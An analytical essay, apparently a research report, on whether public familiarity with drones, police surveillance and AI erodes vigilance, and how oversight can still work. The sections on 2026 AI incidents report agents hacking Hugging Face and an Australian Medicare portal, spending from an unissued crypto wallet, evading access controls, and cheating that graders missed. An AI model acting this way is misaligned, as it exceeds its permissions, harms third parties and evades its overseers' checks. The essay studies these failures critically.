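In between, respondents had considered what drones might do, from disaster relief to advertising, and what might go wrong. The survey can't show which of these questions changed their minds. But a few minutes of questions shifted British opinion, and a researcher comparing two surveys taken years apart might easily have attributed a shift of that size to growing familiarity. Respondents were told to think only of civilian drones, so the survey could not test whether their approval extended to weapons.

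### Does familiarity with AI carry over to weapons?

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) tested more broadly whether acceptance spreads. They asked separate samples of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and 2020 how much they supported autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. In 2020 they also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on their use of AI at home or at work, their use of services that suggest films or music, and their correct answers to two questions about AI.

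| | Average support in 2018 (1 to 4) | Average support in 2020 (1 to 4) | Difference in support between low and high familiarity, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | 9% higher |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 10% higher |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | 6% higher |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | No significant difference |

People familiar with AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. This evidence suggests that someone who gets used to film recommendations may become more willing to trust a robot surgeon, but not an autonomous weapon.

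The exception for weapons is less firm than the overall score suggests. Horowitz and colleagues also examined the parts of the score separately, and found that people who used AI at home or at work were significantly more supportive of weapons too. Those who used film and music recommendations were not significantly more supportive. Answering the knowledge questions correctly made no significant difference to support for anything. Also, only 46 of the 1,000 people scored 4 or 5, the top of the scale.

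Support for autonomous vehicles was more strongly associated with using ride-hailing apps than with general familiarity with AI. Among people who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. After allowing for age, education, general familiarity with AI and other differences, the researchers still found support almost 20% higher among ride-hailing users, about twice the difference associated with general familiarity. People who already let a stranger drive them have less to adjust to in a car that drives itself. Acceptance may therefore spread mainly between uses in which people give up the same kind of control, though ride-hailing users may differ from other people in ways the researchers did not measure.

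Support for autonomous weapons fell slightly between 2018 and 2020, by 0.17 points. Chance alone would rarely move an average by more than 0.09 points between samples of this size, assuming individual answers typically varied by about one point around the average. But support also fell by 0.21 points for cyber defence and 0.11 for surgery, so the decline was not limited to weapons. The mission described made a larger difference. In 2020, support for autonomous weapons was 0.28 points higher when the question described a mission of high importance to national security.

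None of this directly tests whether acceptance of drones spreads. The survey asked about autonomous weapons in general, not just aircraft, and did not ask about police or delivery drones. It also compared people with more and less familiarity at a single point in time. To show that acceptance spreads, researchers would have to find that people in a town like Christiansburg became more tolerant of police or military drones after deliveries began, and that people in similar towns without deliveries did not.

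### From waivers to a general rule

Regulators might treat drones as one familiar technology even if the public does not. The FAA's 2016 rule for small drones allowed commercial flights of drones weighing up to 55 pounds, in daylight and within the pilot's sight, with waivers for some longer flights (AIN, 2026). The rule the agency proposed in August 2025 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight at up to 400 feet. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*), which is 24 times the 2016 limit.

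Congress wanted the proposal by September 2024, but the FAA published it nearly 11 months late. According to DroneXL (2026), a presidential order of June 2025 set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final version, which the FAA missed. It also missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July.

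The most contested part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way. Small drones must currently yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft taking off or landing at airports and those flying over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. The FAA reopened public comments in January to hear more on this point.

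The dispute is partly about who must watch for other aircraft. Today an operator who wants to fly a drone beyond their sight must explain to the FAA how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. Most approved operators rely on the positions that other aircraft broadcast, though some also use cameras, microphones or radar, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may broadcast nothing. The proposal would make some of their pilots responsible for spotting drones, which are hard to see from a cockpit.

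If the rule takes effect, the FAA will no longer examine each operator's case for an exception in the same way. FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) describes the standing requirements that would apply instead, which cover how companies build drones, keep them apart from other aircraft, report information and keep records. The FAA also wants drones and other aircraft eventually to exchange their positions, but GAO found that the agency had not settled who would do what, or by when. The Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this.

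A general rule can also get more public scrutiny than the waivers it replaces. Private pilots have argued over this rule for more than a year because its text is public and would affect all of them. Few would have followed a thousand separate waiver applications. The delays have left the older waiver system in place while the number of flights grows, but they are not a sign that the regulator is growing careless.

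### Police drones and the one-week waiver

The FAA made the bigger change in review without a new rule. In April 2025 it simplified its waiver applications, including those that let police and fire departments send a drone from a rooftop to an emergency call while the pilot sits at a desk elsewhere. An FAA representative told EFF that the agency had granted 976 waivers for such operations between 2018 and April 2025, or about 12 a month. According to the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, it then issued more than 950 in eight months, or about 119 a month.

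Other counts are much lower for the early years. Police1, a trade publication, counts just over 50 waivers for these programmes between 2018 and 2024, presumably because it defines them more narrowly. By that count, the acceleration was far greater. NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* reports that approval used to take 11 months or longer and now takes about a week on average.

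Records obtained by EFF show that more than 1,000 public safety agencies received FAA drone waivers between April 2025 and February 2026, but some had yet to start flying. The waivers also expire, DroneXL (2026) reports, which gives the FAA an occasion to review them. How carefully it does so will depend on whether renewal is as quick as approval.

The FAA had reasons to speed up its reviews. A former officer in Pearland, Texas, told the agency that his department's drones reached scenes three to six minutes before officers and let it resolve about a quarter of emergency calls without sending anyone. A faster review may also miss little if most departments propose the same equipment and precautions. The FAA grants a waiver if it finds that the flight can be made safely, so even an 11-month review would not have covered whether residents wanted police filming from above, which is left to states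 and cities to decide.

California requires police to announce plans to acquire drones, adopt a policy before acquiring them, and report on their use every year. Many cities also publish flight logs, some in real time. San Francisco is subject to the state's requirements and publishes a log, so it is a good place to see how far public reporting goes.

Its police began flying drones in 2024, after voters passed Proposition E. Melendez and Myers (2026), in *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, used the city's log to count dozens of flights a month in mid-2024, more than 100 by spring 2025 and more than 600 in February 2026. SF Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026), an article opposing the programme, gives a total of 1,391 flights for January and February 2026, up 673% on a year earlier. That implies about 180 flights in the same months of 2025, and a doubling time of

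12 × ln 2 / ln(1,391/180) ≈ 4 months

The total probably includes training flights, which reached 274 in January.

The log made this growth visible, but it has many gaps. AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA*, a copy of the city's data, lists 7,481 flights up to 30 June 2026. About 12% have no case number, and 27% don't describe the event that prompted the flight. The newest entry was 64 days old when AH Datalytics compiled its page. Some descriptions explain little. An 18-minute flight over Chinatown in April, for example, is listed as a "criminal investigation" and described as "demo / protest". Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, also found vague and missing data in the records.

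Critics used the department's disclosures to argue that it had gone beyond what the city's supervisors approved. In September 2026 the public defender's office, the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and 13 other groups sent the Police Commission a letter, quoted in 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026). They wrote that in less than a year, deployments had grown from about 350, which the approved policy allowed, to more than 1,100, which included patrol or general surveillance. In *EFF to San Francisco Police*, Lipton and Hussain (2026) similarly argue that the department's use of drones outpaced its written policy. A reporter had also found months of police drone data on an unsecured web link.

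The commission postponed its vote on a new drone policy and told the department to answer the objections. *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that in October the commission advanced an amended version by five votes to one. The policy would ban "general surveillance" and require a warrant to look deliberately into a home or an enclosed private yard. It would also let police use drones for "public safety", which could cover many uses. The Board of Supervisors still has to approve it.

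These events fit the alarm view fairly well. Flights multiplied for two years before the leak and the critics' letter brought the subject back to the commission, which led to a warrant rule. But by then the drones had made thousands of flights, and the critics could count them only because the city required a log.

### Emergencies, rubbish and number plates

Most San Francisco voters appear comfortable with police drones. GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026) reports that 72% of 662 voters polled in July supported using drones and cameras after an emergency call. Proposition E passed with 54% in 2024, but it also covered car chases and police paperwork, so comparing the two results does not show whether opinion about drones changed.

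In the same poll, 67% supported using drones against illegal dumping, which city supervisors had approved for the public works department in June. Support for using them to respond to emergencies was only slightly higher. Acceptance could have spread from a serious use to a minor one, but the result could equally reflect San Franciscans' dislike of dumping. Both uses target people breaking the law, and in the 2004 discussion groups on British street cameras, people also tended to accept new uses that seemed to serve that purpose. A question about flights over protests would have been a harder test of whether acceptance spreads.

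A citywide poll can also hide differences of opinion between people who live under the flights and those who don't. Melendez and Myers found that police drones flew mainly over the Mission, South of Market and Tenderloin neighbourhoods. Most voters in such a poll would live elsewhere and could support the flights without often hearing them.

Distrust doesn't seem to spread automatically either. Many American councils have rejected Flock's number-plate cameras. Flock also sells police drones, and EFF says the company has made them able to read plates too. That is a clear case of function creep, yet more than 1,000 agencies obtained drone waivers while the backlash against the cameras was beginning. Most of the camera cancellations came after February 2026, when EFF's count of waivers ends, so it is too early to say whether the same councils will turn against drones.

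### Weapons and distance

After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a United Nations conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

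Oversight here is starting from very little, so familiarity has had little to weaken. The agreement shows that a subject can stay on an official agenda for 13 years without being part of most people's daily lives. Organized groups probably helped. Horowitz and colleagues credit the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and public figures such as Elon Musk with quickly making the public and political leaders aware of the dangers.

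Of the four technologies in the 2018 and 2020 surveys, people worried most about autonomous weapons, specifically the danger to civilians. So if Americans pay little attention to these weapons, it is probably not because they are unconcerned. But few Americans will be near one in use. A Christiansburg resident who dislikes drone noise can complain to the company or the town, and a San Franciscan can speak at a commission meeting. People living under a foreign military's drones have no comparable way to reach the voters and legislators who could restrain it.

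The air-crash research by García-Gavilanes and colleagues suggests that this kind of distance has a large effect on attention, since readers of English Wikipedia looked up North American airlines' crashes far more than African airlines' equally deadly ones. Those readers had not lived with African crashes and grown used to them. If drone strikes follow the same pattern, most Americans would pay little attention to even the first strike abroad.

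A study of news coverage could separate the effects of distance and familiarity. Researchers would need a list of strikes from a source other than the news, so that it included unreported strikes. They could then count the stories about each strike, allowing for the number of deaths. If familiarity were the main cause, coverage would start high and shrink as strikes became routine. If distance mattered more, coverage would be low from the beginning and would jump whenever a victim came from the newspaper's own country, however many strikes had come before. Secrecy would complicate the comparison, because officials may tell journalists less about later strikes, which would also reduce coverage.

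Military organizations are meanwhile preparing to use more of these systems. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If both timetables hold, the command will have been operating for more than a year before the experts in Geneva have to finish their text.

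## Does the pattern hold for general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of work, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini. About one American adult in 20 has ridden in a driverless car, but about half use chatbots. If familiarity alone reduces concern, it could have done so for far more people with chatbots than with driverless cars.

### Concern has not fallen as use has spread

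The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The answers below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The last column gives the share of adults who said in the same years, sometimes in separate surveys, that they used ChatGPT, as reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

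| | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | Not yet released |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | No figure |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Concern rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and summer 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, while the share of adults using ChatGPT has more than doubled. This counts against the simple view that concern erodes as people get used to a technology.

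Changes in wording probably don't explain the pattern. In 2021 Pew began the question with a short definition of AI programs. A year later it left the definition out, and the level of concern was almost the same. Pew also reworded the ChatGPT question in 2026, which may have affected the latest figure, but use had already risen from 18% to 34% under the old wording.

Excitement is the only measure in the table that has halved. Its half-life is about four and a half years, but nearly all of the fall came before August 2023, so a smooth curve would describe it badly. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes Americans as increasingly worried over the years. That is true of the whole period, but since 2023 the growth has been in specific fears. For example, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

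Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show a less steady trend. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The fall fits either the erosion view or the learning view. The rise is hard to explain by erosion, but learning could explain it, since people can also learn from experience that a risk is larger than they thought.

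Young adults have changed their minds the most. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young people are also among the heaviest users of chatbots. By contrast, young people were more comfortable with driverless cars than older people were, and less keen on regulation.

None of these surveys shows whether individuals worry less once they start using a chatbot. New users might become calmer while the news makes everyone else more anxious, and the two changes could cancel out. People may also be worried about something they learn little about by using a chatbot, such as whether their employer will replace them with one.

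### Did the failures of 2026 raise the alarm?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that some of its AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. An agent is a model that acts by itself, such as by running programs or using websites. If alarm works the way its defenders think, concern should have risen when this became known.

General opinion barely moved after OpenAI disclosed several of these incidents. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before the incidents (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, after the disclosures, it was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

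Polls on the pace of AI show a similar result. In February 2026, 63% of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was developing too quickly in a late-September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The comparison is loose because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas about 97% of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of its three main answers.

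One reason may be that most people were more worried about human misuse of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm. A question about day-to-day life is also a poor way to detect alarm over a break-in at a distant company.

Answer options can shift survey results much more than any of these events did. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys. In March, Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 55% expected more harm than good. In May, Gallup offered "equal amounts", which 52% chose, and 39% saw more harm. Comparing Gallup's 2025 figure with Quinnipiac's 2026 figure would show a rise of 24 points, much of it produced by the difference in questions. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

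In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of people with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively had risen from 62% in 2024 to 67%. People who expect little from regulators may not complain to them, even if they are worried.

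### Nineteen disclosures and one response

OpenAI set up a public page for misbehaving agents after some of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. By 16 October the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. On 26 June, for example, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

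The incident with the largest known political effect was a breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent hacked the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

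| 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
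| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator | 144 |

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review it had ordered, including one to consider criminal law reform. The government's review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

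The planned regulator could penalize companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the rules would apply to every company that wants to offer the most advanced AI in Australia. The rules are still only planned, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) had reported in September that new laws would start in 2027.

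This is good evidence for part of the alarm view. A breach with little direct harm led to a broad response. The government was still working on it seven weeks after the prime minister's office heard about the breach, far longer than most attention to an air crash lasts.

The delay before anyone raised the alarm is a more serious problem. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's permits only 22 days after the crash. A crash on a San Francisco street has witnesses, whereas nobody in Australia appears to have noticed the breach, and OpenAI found it only by going back over billions of training and test runs. The misuse of number-plate cameras also came to light only because somebody checked records.

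Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI's later disclosures drew less coverage than its earlier ones. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the first batch under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) all reported them promptly. Fortune also covered the four that followed in October. These articles are too few to show whether coverage is rising or falling.

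A proper count would compare the number of articles published in the week after each batch, adjusting for how serious the incidents were. It would treat Australian coverage separately, because the victim was local. It would also adjust for batching, since six incidents released together may produce one news story where six separate announcements would have produced several.

The number of disclosures is a poor measure of danger. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a company that discloses none may not have looked.

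### Are AI companies drifting as NASA did?

Even if the erosion view is wrong about the public, it could still hold for the companies. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to the leading AI companies. They draw four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and argue that all four are at work in AI.

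| Mechanism | How it weakens safety | Evidence offered for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People urging caution have to prove the danger | Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Each uneventful release makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings don't reach the people who decide | Safety researchers who resigned, saying their companies put products first |
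| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Barkett and colleagues draw their historical evidence from the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees did much of the plane's safety certification on the FAA's behalf, and Barkett and colleagues think AI companies certify themselves in a similar way.

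The argument rests heavily on analogy, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them well, so the cases show how organizations drift but not how often drift ends in disaster. They also accept that resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with drift but don't prove it, since both could come from companies learning under difficult conditions.

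Their point about oversight is the best supported, because anyone can see who writes and enforces the companies' policies. In the Medicare case, for example, Australia had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agent had done. The claim about false assurance is harder to establish. Vaughan could follow NASA's reviews from flight to flight and see the standard loosen, but outsiders have no comparable record of how AI companies decide to release a model.

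Barkett and colleagues propose testing their theory on successive versions of the companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are drifting. The timing of revisions is a better test than whether they loosen the rules, because a company that is learning would also loosen its rules if it found good evidence that a risk was small. Even the timing could be ambiguous, because a competitor's new model may itself provide new safety information.

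OpenAI's reaction to its incidents does not look like simple drift. In a published report, the company told Fortune's readers that it had strengthened security, stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. It also said in September that the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. However, NASA's engineers also formally acknowledged a growing risk before each decision to fly. If OpenAI takes the next similar breach as seriously as this one, that will be evidence against drift, but the comparison with NASA will be much stronger if the company classifies the breach as a known problem.

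AI training also creates a danger that the shuttle did not have. Accepting O-ring erosion did not make later O-rings erode faster, but a model may cheat more because a grader missed its earlier cheating. Companies use other models to grade a model's work, and training reinforces whatever earns a good grade. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has suggested that earlier rewards for undetected cheating may have led to the Hugging Face hack.

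### Will institutions have time, and will they still have power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep it under control through familiar institutions and its largest effects will probably take decades. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

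They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the slower work of changing how people and organizations operate. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable and satisfy regulators. This tends to take longer for more dangerous uses, so institutions would get many chances to learn from small failures before large ones became possible. On this account, people who relax about chatbots may be making a sensible judgement about the uses they know.

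Rapid progress in what models can do does not refute this view, which is mainly about how fast society puts AI to consequential use. The survey figures can support either side. About half of American adults now use chatbots, which is fast adoption, but only 24% use them daily, and the most common use is searching for information.

The Medicare breach is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The Australian agency had not adopted OpenAI's agent, so caution about new technology did not protect it. Slow adoption protects a hospital from mistakes by its own AI, but not from somebody else's agent reaching it over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the portal had an ordinary security weakness, which ordinary security work could fix, and they favour making society more resilient to such failures over trying to prevent every one. That is a reasonable answer to a minor breach, but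 it is less reassuring if agents become able to find weaknesses faster than agencies can repair them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any sudden disaster or AI rebellion. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to the public, even if elections and consumer choice continued in name.

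Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another. A company that no longer needed many workers might use its wealth to influence the law, and the new law might let it replace even more workers. Each step could make commercial sense to the people taking it.

This is a more fundamental problem than inattention. The alarm view assumes that people can still force a response once they notice a failure. American towns could stop paying for number-plate cameras, and California could withdraw autonomous vehicles' permission to use its freeways. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could remain as worried as they are today and follow every incident, yet have less and less effect, and surveys of concern would not detect the change.

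Their argument is mostly theoretical, and there is little evidence for it so far. Australia's government responded forcefully to a powerful foreign company over a minor breach, which suggests that it still answers to its public. People might also use AI to watch their governments more closely. But the argument concerns a much deeper dependence on AI than exists now. One early sign of such dependence would be an agency that kept using a model after a serious failure because its staff could no longer do the work.

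### How good a guide are cars, drones and cameras?

Failures of general-purpose AI are usually harder to see than crashes. People notice when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, but such errors are little help in predicting what an agent might do inside a company's test system. By the rule of three, someone who has used a chatbot 10,000 times without serious harm can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3 in 10,000 for the way she uses it. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find its incidents. In this respect general-purpose AI is closer to police searches of camera records than to robotaxis, so the reassuring evidence from San Francisco's streets doesn't apply well to it.

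AI also changes faster than self-driving cars do, though the name stays the same. Waymo's software changes constantly, but its cars still carry people across a city, as they did several years ago. ChatGPT began as a program for conversation, whereas OpenAI's newer models can also act as agents. Pew's 2021 definition of AI gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. Someone who answered Pew's question in both 2021 and 2026 was probably thinking of very different things each time.

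AI models are replaced so quickly that people's experience of them goes out of date. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI was testing a model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by 16 October its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's flagship. Suppose a company replaces its leading model every four months. Strong opposition to driverless cars in San Francisco had a half-life of about 19.5 months, or roughly five generations of models. People base their sense of normal temperatures on weather going back two to eight years, or six to 24 generations. If people adjusted to AI at either speed, much of the experience behind their judgement would be of models that had since been replaced.

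Frequent changes to AI systems could affect vigilance in two ways. People might go on trusting a familiar name after the system behind it had become more dangerous. Or the changes might keep AI from seeming familiar, which would explain why concern has stayed high while use has grown. The second possibility is partly compatible with the view that familiarity erodes vigilance, because it implies that concern would start to fall if progress slowed. Researchers could test this by surveying the same people about AI just before and just after a major release, and again during a long gap between releases.

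A few companies control the most advanced AI, just as a few control robotaxis. This concentration makes oversight easier, because a regulator has only a few companies to watch and one decision can cover all of a company's models, as when OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing. But it also weakens customer pressure. More than 280 local governments each decided to leave their number-plate camera contracts, whereas cancelling a ChatGPT subscription would not have protected Australia's Medicare portal, because the agent that breached it was internal and no customer was using it.

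A late response can undo the harm from some failures but not others. Australian officials could repair the portal, just as California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded, and nobody can make copied data secret again. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be irreversible and too unclear for investigators to learn from.

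The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in 1980. A technology is easiest to control before it is widely used, but people usually don't understand its effects until afterward. Britain has taken almost three decades to go from first using face recognition on street cameras to promising a law on it, and a court could still order the police to stop using it. Australia is moving much faster on AI, but even if its new laws start in January 2027, they will come more than six months after the breach and apply to newer models than the one that caused it.

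## Can democratic oversight work when the public is not watching?

Suppose a hidden fault in a robotaxi fleet causes one incident a month, and each incident has a 10% chance of reaching the public. The public would then first hear of one after an average of 1 / 0.1 = 10 months. If the cars become so familiar that only 2% of incidents reach the public, the average rises to 1 / 0.02 = 50 months.

Now suppose an inspector checks the fleet every six months, with an 80% chance of catching the fault each time. A fault that starts at a random moment waits three months on average for its first inspection. Catching it takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 inspections on average, and the extra quarter of an inspection adds a quarter of six months:

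3 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 months

The inspector takes 4.5 months on average, whether or not the public is looking. If both are looking independently, the average is shorter.

| Average months to find the fault | 10% of incidents reach the public | 2% reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| Public alarms only | 10 | 50 |
| Inspections only | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 3.2 | 4.2 |

With inspections in place, losing most of the public's attention costs one month instead of 40.

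The example assumes that incidents happen at random at a steady rate, that one public report is enough to expose the fault, and that somebody acts on it at once. Its most doubtful assumption is that every inspection is a fresh chance to find the fault, because an inspector who missed a fault by using the wrong test will probably miss it again. Alarms work much better when incidents are common. At 100 incidents a month, the public would hear of one within about two weeks even if only 2% became public. Inspections are therefore most valuable for rare faults and for those that passers-by can't see.

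### Deadlines and Section 702

A sunset clause makes legislators return to a subject even if nobody has complained. One of the longest-running American examples is in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up Americans' messages to and from those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant.

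| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed the power for five years, unchanged |
| End of 2017 | Renewed it for six years in January 2018, with modest changes |
| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with 56 changes |
| April 2026 | Passed short extensions, then let it lapse on 12 June |

The 2012 renewal of Section 702 was the closest to routine. The deadline forced Congress to vote before most people knew what was in dispute, because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had not yet revealed how the agency used the power. Later renewals were harder. In 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote. Opposition to Section 702 grew as the law aged, whereas familiarity alone would have reduced it.

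The FBI's searches of Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That is a drop of 94%, but it is hard to say how much of it the deadlines caused. The FBI had its own approval procedures, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. The prospect of a difficult renewal may have encouraged the bureau to tighten them. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics of the law disagree about how to interpret the numbers. Searches rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025, which the Director of National Intelligence's office described as a slight increase.

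*Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how legislators from both parties held out overnight for a warrant requirement in April 2026, and Congress extended the power for only ten days. A three-year renewal later passed the House but stalled in the Senate. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting against it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Warrants were only part of the dispute, because many Democrats were protesting against President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as temporary intelligence chief. Objecting to who would hold a power is legitimate scrutiny, but a new appointment might have ended that objection without any change to the law.

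Then the power expired, but the surveillance continued. A special court approves the programme's procedures for a year at a time, and its approvals remain valid after the law expires. The latest approval runs until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law lapsed. Roll Call reported that the urgency had largely faded by mid-July. In early 2024 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had objected that another such approval would let the surveillance continue even if Congress refused to renew the law.

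The long grace period weakens the deadline, but it also helps legislators who want reform. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on the surveillance, urged members not to let warnings of an immediate loss of intelligence frighten them into renewing the law unchanged. An abrupt end would have been a serious threat, because the government had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When the approval expires, it will generally need an individual court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

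By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the defence bill it must pass every year. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the bill this way because members would have little chance to debate the surveillance separately. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the law, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

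A deadline can therefore bring either scrutiny or a routine renewal. Section 702 got more scrutiny once legislators had information about how agencies used it and a few of them cared enough to block a vote. Neither condition required most of the public to pay attention. A sunset clause for police cameras or AI would probably work better if officials had to publish, several months before the vote, an account of how they had used the power.

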